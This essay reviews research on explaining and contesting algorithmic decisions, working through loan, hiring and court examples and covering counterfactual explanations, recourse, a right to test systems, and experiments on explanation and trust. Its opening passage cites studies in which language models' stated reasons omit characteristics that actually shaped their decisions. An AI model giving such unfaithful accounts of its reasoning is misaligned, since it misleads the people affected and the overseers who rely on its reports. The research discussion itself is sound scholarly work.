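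There is also evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

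gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains were between 11 and 37 per cent. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation can convey most of what matters to a decision and still omit a characteristic that changes 4% of decisions. An applicant could reasonably use such an explanation to plan, but it would not prove that the lender ignored her religion. All these models are older than the best current ones, so the rates may have changed.

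Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations written by a different model, even a stronger one. This suggests that if a second model supplied the reasons, as Muralidharan and Savulescu propose, the applicant would learn less about what the first model would do if she applied again. The finding does not refute their proposal, because they never claimed that those reasons would be faithful.

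People can receive unequal justifications for the same decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that rejects two equally qualified candidates. It tells the candidate with a typically White male name what experience he lacks and that he might be reconsidered once he has it. It tells the candidate with a typically Black female name only that she does not meet the requirements. An audit that checked only whether the stated reasons were consistent might miss this difference, because both explanations could be true.

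### Explaining the decision without explaining the software

Buijsman looks for a way to give people real reasons without waiting for software that can explain itself. Buijsman first argues that outcomes can suffer when people rely on an accurate system too much or too little. In an experiment by Spatola that Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after it began to make more mistakes.

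Explanations can also help people correct mistakes later. Someone who thinks a bank has the wrong data may only need to see that data, but someone who objects to the bank's reasoning has to know what it was. Developers can sometimes diagnose a fault from outputs alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Subtler faults are harder to find that way, though Buijsman admits that even with an explanation, they may not be easy to fix.

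Buijsman adds to these considerations the procedural arguments of writers such as Vredenburgh and Lazar. Both lines of argument seem to require explainable AI, but with current methods, strictly requiring it would keep AI out of high-risk decisions. Buijsman therefore requires an explanation only of the final decision, and would avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision, leaving a person only to check it.

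Three examples show other roles for these systems. One system suggests possibilities for a doctor to consider and tests to run, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor then uses the test results to explain her diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images separately, and a woman had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. A health insurer used software to pay claims that scored highly enough, while an employee decided all the others without AI assistance, so everyone whose claim failed could get reasons from the person who rejected it.

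This meets the objection about hidden grounds better than a second model does, because the reasons come from whoever made the decision. People may misreport their own reasons too, but a claimant can at least question the employee. The mechanism still matters, however. Suppose two districts each send the insurer 1,000 valid claims. The software pays 900 from one and 600 from the other, and the employee wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the rest. She then rejects 10 valid claims from the first district and 40 from the second. She can explain each rejection honestly, but none of her explanations will reveal why valid claims from the second district are rejected four times as often.

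The gap is smaller in the screening example. If the software alone flags a woman's scan, nobody may be able to tell her what it detected. The clinic can justify further tests by pointing to the system's record of finding cancers, and the tests should soon provide a diagnosis that a doctor can explain. That seems acceptable, though refusing her treatment on the same basis would not.

### Who needs which account

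Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that the duty to make algorithms explicable is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something weightier overrides it. In an emergency, for example, speed may matter more. Explicability supports the autonomy of people who use software to make decisions, and it gives the people they decide about a sound basis for trust.

Susan and Dave mainly need a justification, because they have to choose a treatment and can test the reasons against Dave's notes and values. They can manage without the mechanism if there is good evidence that the system is reliable for patients like him. The system's developers and regulators need to know the mechanism, or at least what the system predicts and from what data, because otherwise they may be unable to repair it.

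When an institution refuses a person something, such as a loan, she needs parts of both the mechanism and the justification. She needs the institution's justification for its rule to judge whether the rule is fair, and the data it used about her to check whether it applied the rule correctly. If she has grounds to suspect discrimination, even a good justification is not enough, because she wants to know whether she would have received the loan if she had been a man. She doesn't have to examine the model herself, since an independent auditor could test this and tell her the result.

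Anyone who tells a woman why a bank refused her a loan should be honest about whether the reasons justify the decision or explain how it was made. If one model made the decision and another wrote the refusal letter, the bank may be able to say truthfully that having only a year in her job is a good reason to refuse her. But it can't say that this is why it refused her unless it has checked that the first model's decision depended on it.

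## Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

Even a true explanation may not help someone find the mistake in a decision. Suppose that another lender approves anyone who scores at least 50 points under this rule:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds − 20 × missed payments

An applicant who earns £40,000 and has one missed payment on her record scores 40 + 20 − 20 = 40, so the lender refuses her. If she earned £20,000 more, she would score 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 and get the loan. If she had no missed payment, she would score 40 + 20 = 60 and also get it. The lender could truthfully tell her either of these things.

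Now suppose she has never missed a payment, but a credit agency put someone else's missed payment on her record. If the lender mentions the missed payment, she will know something is wrong, but if it mentions only her income, she will probably conclude that she has to earn more. She won't learn in either case whether the rule is fair, even though it deducts as many points for one missed payment as it adds for her whole salary.

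### How counterfactual explanations work

Both statements are counterfactual explanations, which describe how a decision depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works inside. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations to get round the complexity and secrecy of many models. Their example is an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000.

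They hoped these explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. They wanted companies to provide them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program starts with the applicant's data and searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Somebody first has to decide how to measure the size of a change. Suppose a loan applicant is £20,000 short of the required income and has one missed payment, and correcting either would get her the loan. If a programmer counts every £1,000 of income as one unit and every missed payment as ten, the program reports the missed payment, because 10 units is a smaller change than 20. If the programmer counts a missed payment as thirty units, the program reports her income instead. The lender's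 rule is the same in both cases, but if one of the two entries is wrong, only one of these choices would lead her to the error.

Wachter and colleagues recognised that no single measure suits every case, and suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. They also noted that a counterfactual describes what a decision-maker responds to, which may have little to do with reality. In a footnote, they imagined someone who thinks a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. If the lender gave Capricorns ten extra points, it could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in early January. She would see that this was absurd because she knows that birthdays don't affect whether people repay loans, but she doesn't know how many points a lender should deduct for a missed payment.

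### The moral case for recourse

Counterfactuals soon became the usual way to offer recourse. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) argues that people need recourse to plan their lives. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family, so one refusal can upset the whole plan. In a New Jersey study it cites, 42 per cent of people who lost their driving licences said they also lost their jobs, and 45 per cent of those could not find another. People who do not expect to recover from such setbacks have little reason to plan far ahead.

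Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is valuable even to someone who never has to use it. They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides some benefit in a range of possible circumstances and not just in the actual ones. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still take your side if it became inconvenient. Similarly, a person who has recourse knows that she could put things right if a decision went against her. Kantians can reach the same conclusion from human dignity, which they connect with the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

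It is harder to turn a counterfactual into useful advice. An extra £20,000 may be a realistic aim for a trainee lawyer but not for someone who looks after a disabled parent. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes the usual promise as being that the same model will reverse its decision if nothing else changes, but lenders change their models. If this lender raised its pass mark to 55 while the applicant was looking for better-paid work, it would refuse her again when she returned with an income of £60,000 and a score of 50. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also worry that people who cannot follow the advice will blame themselves.

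*From Explanation to Recommendation* therefore treats recourse as recommending something rather than explaining a decision. Its ethical standards come from the capability approach, which focuses on people's real opportunities to do and be what they value. By that standard, three recommendations that all required longer working hours would be no use to the carer.

### Why recourse assumes that the decision was correct

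Recourse makes sense if the lender was right. If the applicant did miss a payment, and people with her income and record often fail to repay, a higher income might make her more likely to repay as well as raising her score. But if the missed payment is an error, following the same advice would mean earning 50% more to get a loan that, with a clean record, she would have qualified for on half her present salary.

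To avoid this problem, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a notice that offers both recourse and an appeal against faulty or incomplete data. It would list changes that would reverse the decision, tell people how to appeal if they believe their data should already show those changes, and give everyone else a deadline for making them.

This would work for the applicant if the notice mentioned the missed payment. But programs that generate recourse advice are supposed to leave out anything a person cannot change, and nobody can undo a payment missed last year. A notice from such a program might mention only her income, which the lender has recorded correctly, so she would have no reason to appeal.

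### Whether a counterfactual reveals the error

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require the information to be enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision. Even by this lower standard, they find counterfactual explanations unreliable.

Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio she would have needed, she can work out that hers is already low enough. But such errors are more or less random, so the bank can't know which counterfactual would reveal one. They think it would be easier and more effective to ask applicants to check the data on file. For the loan applicant, that could be a single line stating that she has missed one payment. She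 would spot the mistake whichever counterfactual the lender had chosen, and would also notice if the lender had her income wrong.

The right counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. A man who learns that an employer would have interviewed him if he had been white, with everything else the same, has grounds to contest the rejection, even if another year's experience would also have got him the interview. But an employer may have to check many counterfactuals to rule out discrimination. A model might favour white men without favouring white women or other men, so a woman who is not white would discover this only from a counterfactual that changes both her race and her sex. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

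Recourse also tends to leave out the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race, sex and age. And an institution that selects the explanations can avoid the embarrassing ones, a practice Huang and Grote call "explanation hacking". A lender that knew its payment records were unreliable could cite income to every applicant and never mention missed payments.

Sometimes the data are correct and the model is usually right, but the person is an exception. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue, so the model's pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation could help him show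 that the pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knows how vegan diets and thalassaemia affect iron levels and that a lack of iron causes fatigue.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people themselves choose a limited number of changes to test, with help from a case worker, as in Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts. A case worker who had handled other credit disputes might suggest that the applicant test her application without the missed payment. The number of tests is limited because unlimited testing could let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much it is acceptable to spend. The proposal also does not fully answer Pamuk's objection that counterfactuals promise to empower people but leave them dependent on experts and officials.

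### What would justify reversing the decision

A lender might agree to look at a case again and still see no reason to change the result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make it do so by its own standards. They start with what the lender wants to know, which is whether the applicant would repay. Let *y* be 1 if she would and 0 if she would not. The lender cannot observe *y*, so it has to rely on her characteristics, *x*, such as her income and payment record. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with those characteristics would repay, and let *τ* be the probability that the lender requires. The lender does not know *p*(*x*) either. It has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the data on file, x̃, which may be wrong. It therefore approves her if

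p̂(x̃) > *τ*

Suppose *τ* is 80 per cent and a score of 50 corresponds to an estimate just above it. Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal normatively contestable if the applicant would in fact have repaid. They call it epistemically contestable if the true probability that she would repay, given her true characteristics, is above 80 per cent. A refusal may therefore be mistaken because her file is wrong, because the model misjudges people like her, or because she would repay even though most people with her characteristics would not.

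They prove that common kinds of explanation cannot establish any of these things, even when people combine them with sound intuitions. For example, a man who really did miss a payment and earns £59,900 scores 49.95, and the lender tells him that he would have got the loan if he earned £60,000. He objects that £100 should not make a difference. If he is right that the two cases deserve the same result, the lender has decided one of them wrongly, but the wrong decision may be the one to lend at £60,000. The counterfactual therefore shows only that there is an error close to his case.

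Freiesleben and colleagues prove related results for two other methods. LIME, which estimates each input's influence, might show a refused loan applicant that a higher income lowers the model's estimate for people like him. That would suggest the model is inaccurate for some applicants like him, but his own refusal could still be correct. Anchors, which finds conditions that are almost always enough to produce a given result, has a similar limitation. People's intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because the 17-year-old cannot legally take on the debt.

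These results are compatible with Huang and Grote's more modest hopes for counterfactuals, since a nearby error might be enough for a review. But such an error is weak evidence, because most models make errors somewhere.

Proof that the data are wrong is a much stronger basis for contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is correct, the person can prove her true characteristics, and the model gives a different result for them. The loan applicant meets these conditions if she can prove that she never missed a payment, because her score rises from 40 to 60. A man who earns £15,000 and has the same false entry on his record does not meet them, because his score rises only from 27.5 to 47.5, which is still too low for the loan. He should still get a corrected record. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people what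 data the institution used about them and letting them see what results the model gives for other values.

Assuming that the lender's model is correct helps the applicant, because the lender can hardly reject that assumption while relying on the model. The assumption does not help someone who thinks that twenty points is too much for a missed payment. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections to what a decision-maker values or which data it uses.

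An applicant can also challenge the model by comparing it with others. Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers they use to start training, and different choices often produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender could have produced a rule that predicts repayment just as well but deducts only ten points for a missed payment. Under that rule, the applicant would have scored 50 and got the loan, even with the error on her record.

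Freiesleben and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from disagreements between equally good models. Suppose the applicant's file is correct, and 70 of 100 such models would refuse her a loan while 30 would approve it. Then 70 models are wrong about her if she ought to get the loan, and 30 are wrong if she ought not to. Either way, the lender's method of producing models gives the wrong answer in her case at least 30 per cent of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how many models would approve them and how many would refuse.

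The split shows that her result depended partly on luck. That seems a good reason for someone to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. It does not mean there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the lender was wrong to refuse her. Either all 70 refusals are wrong or none is, and we cannot tell which from the split alone.

Finally, a person may have relevant evidence that the model does not use. Suppose the applicant did miss a payment, but only because her bank's computers failed, and she has a letter from the bank confirming this. Her record is accurate, and the lender may be right about most people who miss a payment, but the letter makes it more likely that she will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence and say that institutions should let people submit it. They argue that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong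 decisions, as long as the decision-maker estimates probabilities perfectly.

Extra evidence does not, on average, increase the number of mistakes if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. It can if the lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment. For example, if 200 applicants look alike and 170 of them would repay, the lender approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 100, in which 95 and 75 would repay. The lender now refuses the second group, so it makes 80 mistakes: 5 approved applicants who don't repay and 75 refused applicants who would have. It may still prefer this result, because a bad loan costs it more than a lost customer. Extra evidence improves decisions by the lender's standard, but it may leave applicants as a group worse off.

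### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people need a right to evidence as well as explanations. An applicant who is told that her credit history was too short cannot check from this whether the lender assessed it correctly. Stewart would let people submit changed versions of their applications and see how the scores change. They could request this within 30 days of an unfavourable decision and run up to 50 tests on the version of the system that decided their case, but they would not see the code. The main difference from a counterfactual explanation is that the person affected chooses what to vary, rather than the institution.

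The loan applicant could enter her application without the missed payment and see her score rise from 40 to 60. She would know that the entry she disputes decided the outcome. She would still have to prove that the entry was false, because a lender may reasonably treat people who miss payments differently.

The test alone can be enough for an appeal if the change should make no difference. In Stewart's example, an employer's screening software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42, but she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference or give her some relief. A jump of more than 15 percentile points in an applicant's ranking would also be grounds for appeal, even if it did not change the result.

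Tests like these can reveal faults that the lender has not thought to explain. Suppose the loan applicant enters her pay as £20 an hour. She works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, which comes to the same £40,000. If the software uses a 30-hour week for all hourly staff, it will calculate an income of £30,000 and a score of 35. Neither of the original counterfactuals would have revealed this error.

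Lenders may worry that applicants will use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 tests would cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities in a typical complex system. But the same number would fully reveal a simple system. The applicant needs only two tests to work out this lender's rule, because £10,000 more income adds 5 points and removing the missed payment adds 20. Knowing the rule would hardly help an applicant cheat if the lender checks payslips and payment records. The institution might also cheat, by making its system behave better during tests than in real cases. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections and penalties to prevent this.

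Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to show that evidence matters. In the cases that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 out of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 out of 11. Success included settlements of at least $50,000. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

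Stewart says that the difference is almost certainly due in part to selection, since lawyers tend to take cases they can prove. One researcher classified all the cases, and counted borderline ones as having access if the people suing could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is partly a measure of how strong their cases were. The paper also gives the number of cases without access as 11 in one place and 13 in another. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much a right to evidence would help somebody who now has none.

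Full access to evidence about the algorithms also did not help the people who sued online platforms in the six cases. They lost because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The loan applicant would similarly gain little from proving that the lender's rule was unfair if no law forbade it.

### Courts that use AI

Courts have long let people challenge evidence, but judges are starting to use software that litigants cannot easily question. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask how specific and how faithful an explanation of such software must be, and whether a court should accept a less accurate system to get a better explanation. They compare the answers that follow from different theories of fair procedure.

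Existing systems differ in how specific their explanations are. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, predicts the outcomes of cases but comes with only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by their legal merit and gives reasons for each classification. Suppose a court used the lender's score to decide whether a woman could pay off a debt in instalments. If it told her only that the score reflects income and past payments, she would not discover the false entry on her record. Metikoš and van Domselaar find that all the theories favour specific explanations for someone who wants to contest a result.

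Theories differ on whether an explanation must be faithful. Richard Posner's economic approach aims to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and legal procedures. Ronald Dworkin held that a person is entitled to win if the law is on her side, even if society as a whole is worse off. On both views, explanations matter because they help people find errors, so an unfaithful explanation is of little use. In theories based on dignity, taking part in the proceedings matters for its own sake, so a merely plausible explanation can be enough. People already accept such explanations from human judges. Relational theories emphasise whether the court listens to people and treats them as equals, and they may not require faithfulness either.

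Suppose the court wrongly tells the debtor that her score was low because she had changed jobs. She brings a letter from her employer, and the judge listens carefully. She may feel that the court has treated her with respect, but the false missed payment is still on her record. Metikoš and van Domselaar recognise this danger. They prefer the relational approach because it takes account of litigants' unequal time, money and knowledge, but they conclude that explanations must be faithful as well as specific, because people must have an effective chance to correct mistakes.

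Metikoš and van Domselaar would accept a simpler model that is sometimes less accurate in order to get faithful explanations. A strict follower of Dworkin could not accept this if it led to more wrong decisions. They reply that litigants who understand the system might correct enough errors to make up the difference. Suppose that an opaque model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a simpler one gets 120 wrong. If litigants can correct 5 of the opaque model's errors and 30 of the simpler model's, 95 errors remain with the opaque model and 90 with the simpler one. If they correct only 20 of the simpler model's errors, 100 remain, and the opaque model is better. There may be no need to choose, since the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that simple models can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones.

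### Records, time, help and a reviewer with power

Formal results cannot establish how many errors litigants would correct, because that depends on how people behave. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a lender should reverse its decision if a loan applicant proves that she never missed a payment. They assume that the lender will follow its own principles, and they acknowledge that the two sides have opposing interests in many real disputes. A theorem also cannot predict whether the applicant will open the lender's letter, think an appeal is worth the trouble, or find a reviewer who reads what she sends.

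The applicant first needs records. She may need old bank statements to prove that she paid on time, and the lender must have kept the data and the version of the model that it used. Stewart proposes a presumption in the applicant's favour if the lender no longer has the original model, which would stop lenders from benefiting by deleting it.

She also needs enough time. Thirty days may be enough to run a few tests but too short to get a correction from a credit agency in another country. A slow appeal can also come too late to help her. If she wanted the loan to buy a flat, the seller may have found another buyer by the time the decision is reversed six months later. The lender could reduce this risk by showing her the data before it decides.

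Some people cannot contest a decision themselves, however well the institution explains it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient who is on morphine and can concentrate for only a few hours a day. Her insurer refuses to pay for her treatment because it has labelled the treatment "non-routine". Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that family and friends must be able to act for her. A system that accepts appeals only from the account holder, through her own phone, would prevent them from doing so.

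Finally, somebody has to be able to change the result. Stewart points out that people can have good evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer who has no clear standards. They may also win without getting a remedy, as when a credit bureau admits an error but does not correct it. A reviewer who may only check the lender's arithmetic will confirm the applicant's score, because 40 + 20 − 20 is 40. She needs a reviewer who can examine her bank statements, remove the missed payment and recalculate the score. The credit agency must also correct its record, or the next lender will refuse her for the same reason. If she objects to the twenty-point deduction itself, she has to reach someone who can change the rule, which a reviewer of individual cases usually cannot do.

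## Experiments on explanation, trust and willingness to appeal

An explanation may make people less likely to appeal, and a reviewer who can correct mistakes doesn't help people who never appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. This appears to be the research that Brian Barry, a law professor at Trinity, presented at a workshop in 2025. Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Brian Barry* lists the presentation under a title beginning "Explanation matters".

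ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives average answers on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, a more emotional confidence in the process, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

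If the scales ran from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, the explanations moved people from doubting that the process was reliable to being roughly neutral, and most participants probably still leaned towards appealing. The averages do not show how many people changed their minds. The average intention to appeal would fall by 0.8 if 80 in every 100 people moved down one point, or if about 13 in every 100 went from certain to appeal to certain not to and nobody else moved. A court would receive far fewer appeals in the second case.

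The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80, and the explanation of the outcome reduced it by 0.93. So learning only how the AI worked produced most of the reduction, even though it could not have revealed a wrong figure in a person's own file.

### Whether fewer appeals are a good result

An explanation that persuades someone not to appeal may save her months of worry and legal fees if the ruling is correct, but it may lead her to give up a case she should have won if the ruling is wrong. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and 600 of the losers appeal when they get no explanation. The court then tries two kinds of explanation, and each reduces the number of appeals to 450.

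| | Appeals against 900 correct rulings | Appeals against 100 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Explanation that helps people find mistakes | 370 | 80 | 450 |

If every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds, the reassuring explanation leaves 55 wrong rulings in place, 15 more than no explanation would, while the helpful one leaves 20. A researcher who knew only the total number of appeals could not tell the two explanations apart. She would need to compare the share of people with wrong rulings who appeal with the share of people with correct rulings who do. The first share exceeds the second by about 39 percentage points for the helpful explanation, and the two are equal for the reassuring one.

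The three groups that ResponseSource describes differed only in the explanation they received. Its account does not suggest that some participants faced a correct ruling and others a mistaken one, and the researchers could not have calculated the difference without that contrast.

Imagined cases also leave out what people know about their own lives. An explanation that mentioned the false missed payment would probably make the loan applicant more determined to appeal. Someone who imagines losing a court case knows only what the researchers have told her, so she has nothing to check the explanation against unless they include a mistake for her to find.

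The same problem affects the trust scores. An increase in trust is an improvement only if the process was more reliable than people had thought, and the participants had no way to check this. Their trust may have been too low before the explanation or too high after it.

### Earlier experiments on how much explanation helps

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students receiving real grades in an online course. The students marked one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to allow for harsh or unreliable markers. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the algorithm worked, and some saw their original marks and the adjustments as well. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, those who read the explanation trusted the system more than those who saw only the grade, but also showing the original marks and adjustments removed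 this gain. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they saw.

This study is weak evidence that too much transparency reduces trust, though people often cite it for that claim. Dividing its 103 students by the information they received and by whether their grade disappointed them gives groups of about 17 on average. The loss of trust may not have been a bad thing, either. A student who sees that the algorithm lowered her mark has something specific to question, and she may be right to trust it less.

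*"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns et al., 2018) compared four ways of explaining decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. An explanation could state how much each factor counted, what change would have altered the result, which past case was most similar, or how people in the same categories had fared. In an online experiment with 325 people, each of whom saw one style, the style made little difference to how just the decisions seemed, and the kind of decision mattered more. Differences between styles did appear when another 65 people saw several of them. These people tended to think less of explanations based on a similar past case. The first result is closer to the situation of a bank applicant, who normally receives one letter in one style.

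Context also matters in public decisions. For *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen ran survey experiments about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments tested accessibility (whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm) separately from explainability (whether the person affected learns the reasons for the decision). Explainability had the clearer effect on whether people considered the decision trustworthy, but the effects differed between the two cases. This gives some support to the view that publishing code does little for the people affected by a system's decisions.

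In a study of automated loan decisions, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) randomly varied how much each participant learned about the system. Unsurprisingly, more information raised ratings of informational fairness, which is whether people think they have received adequate information about a process and its outcome. The more interesting finding is that people who gave higher ratings also tended to find the system more trustworthy. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to feel well informed, so something else, such as a generally favourable view of technology, could have raised both ratings.

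An experiment with 929 participants, covering four kinds of decision about allocating resources, found evidence against any overall effect of transparency. Getting a favourable result was the strongest single predictor of trust, perceived fairness and acceptance. These findings may not contradict the Dublin study, in which every participant got an unfavourable result. If explanations matter mainly to disappointed people, as Kizilcec's results suggest, an average that includes satisfied people will understate the effect on disappointed ones.

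*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This is probably a fair summary of the evidence on whether explanations raise trust, but the studies define trust and explanation so differently that they do not all measure the same thing. The correlation also does not show how much of the trust was deserved.

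### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person asked to copy five pages, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if told that the person was in a rush, and 93 per cent if told only that the person had to make copies, which they already knew. When the person asked to copy twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they were given no reason or the uninformative one, and 42 per cent agreed if told that the person was in a rush.

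*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar idea with software. Thirty people used an app that recommended food and gave real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But with around ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and people may pay little attention to an app's reasons for suggesting a meal. Langer's results suggest that they would read a court's reasons more carefully. An experiment like the Dublin one could test this by giving another group an explanation with no content. If that explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the others did, participants would have been responding to the court's courtesy in explaining rather than to the content of the explanation.

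Researchers can measure misplaced trust directly when they know the right answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI system's recommendations as they classified reviews as positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Similarly, in the experiment on bar exam predictions described earlier, true but irrelevant information increased agreement with a discriminatory model. Participants in both experiments were judging other people or things. Someone who receives an explanation of her own case may do better, because she often knows facts that the system has wrong.

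Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students at Carnegie Mellon University estimated how much money was in jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They were advised by other students, who could examine the jars more closely. The estimators earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers were also paid according to the estimators' accuracy, while others earned more if the estimates were too high. Some of these latter advisers had their conflict of interest disclosed to the estimators, and others did not.

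Advisers whose conflict stayed secret suggested about $20 on average, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little. Their estimates were more than $1 higher than those of estimators who did not know, and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, and that they also exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected.

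A bank might similarly tell applicants that its software favours profitable customers and then feel free to favour them more. But the experiment tested disclosure of a conflict of interest, not explanation of a decision, and the advisers risked neither their reputations nor a lawsuit. The effect of disclosure also depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest refused it more often if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good where a bank can still change its software than where it cannot.

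People may go along with advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might imply that the adviser was dishonest. A claimant who must tell her caseworker that she is appealing might feel similar pressure to accept the decision. If so, a low number of appeals would not show that claimants trust the agency.

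### What people say they need in order to contest

Interviews can uncover needs that a researcher would not have thought to include in an experiment. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system that looks for illegal holiday rentals and asked what information and procedures they would need to challenge it. The interviews suggest that contesting a decision is cooperative work, because people's ability to do it depends on their dealings with others, such as the officials who handle cases and third parties who can help.

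Suppose the system flags a woman's flat because different people keep arriving with suitcases. The visitors are relatives who come to see her while she recovers from an operation. From a list of the model's factors, she could learn that the number of visitors counted against her. She would still need an official to tell her what evidence would settle the matter, a neighbour to confirm who the visitors were, and perhaps a tenants' group to help with the letter while she is ill. Most experiments on explanation give one person one text to read, so they cannot show whether such help matters more than the wording of the text.

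Yurrita Semperena also tested a more formal procedure. In the experiment, 267 people read about a fictional loan decision that might come with an explanation, human oversight or a chance to appeal. Explanations improved people's ratings of the information they received, and the chance to appeal improved their ratings of the procedure. There was no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. A later study in the same work found that human involvement made decisions seem fairer, but the effect depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from. People may care more about what a human in the process can do than about whether one is involved.

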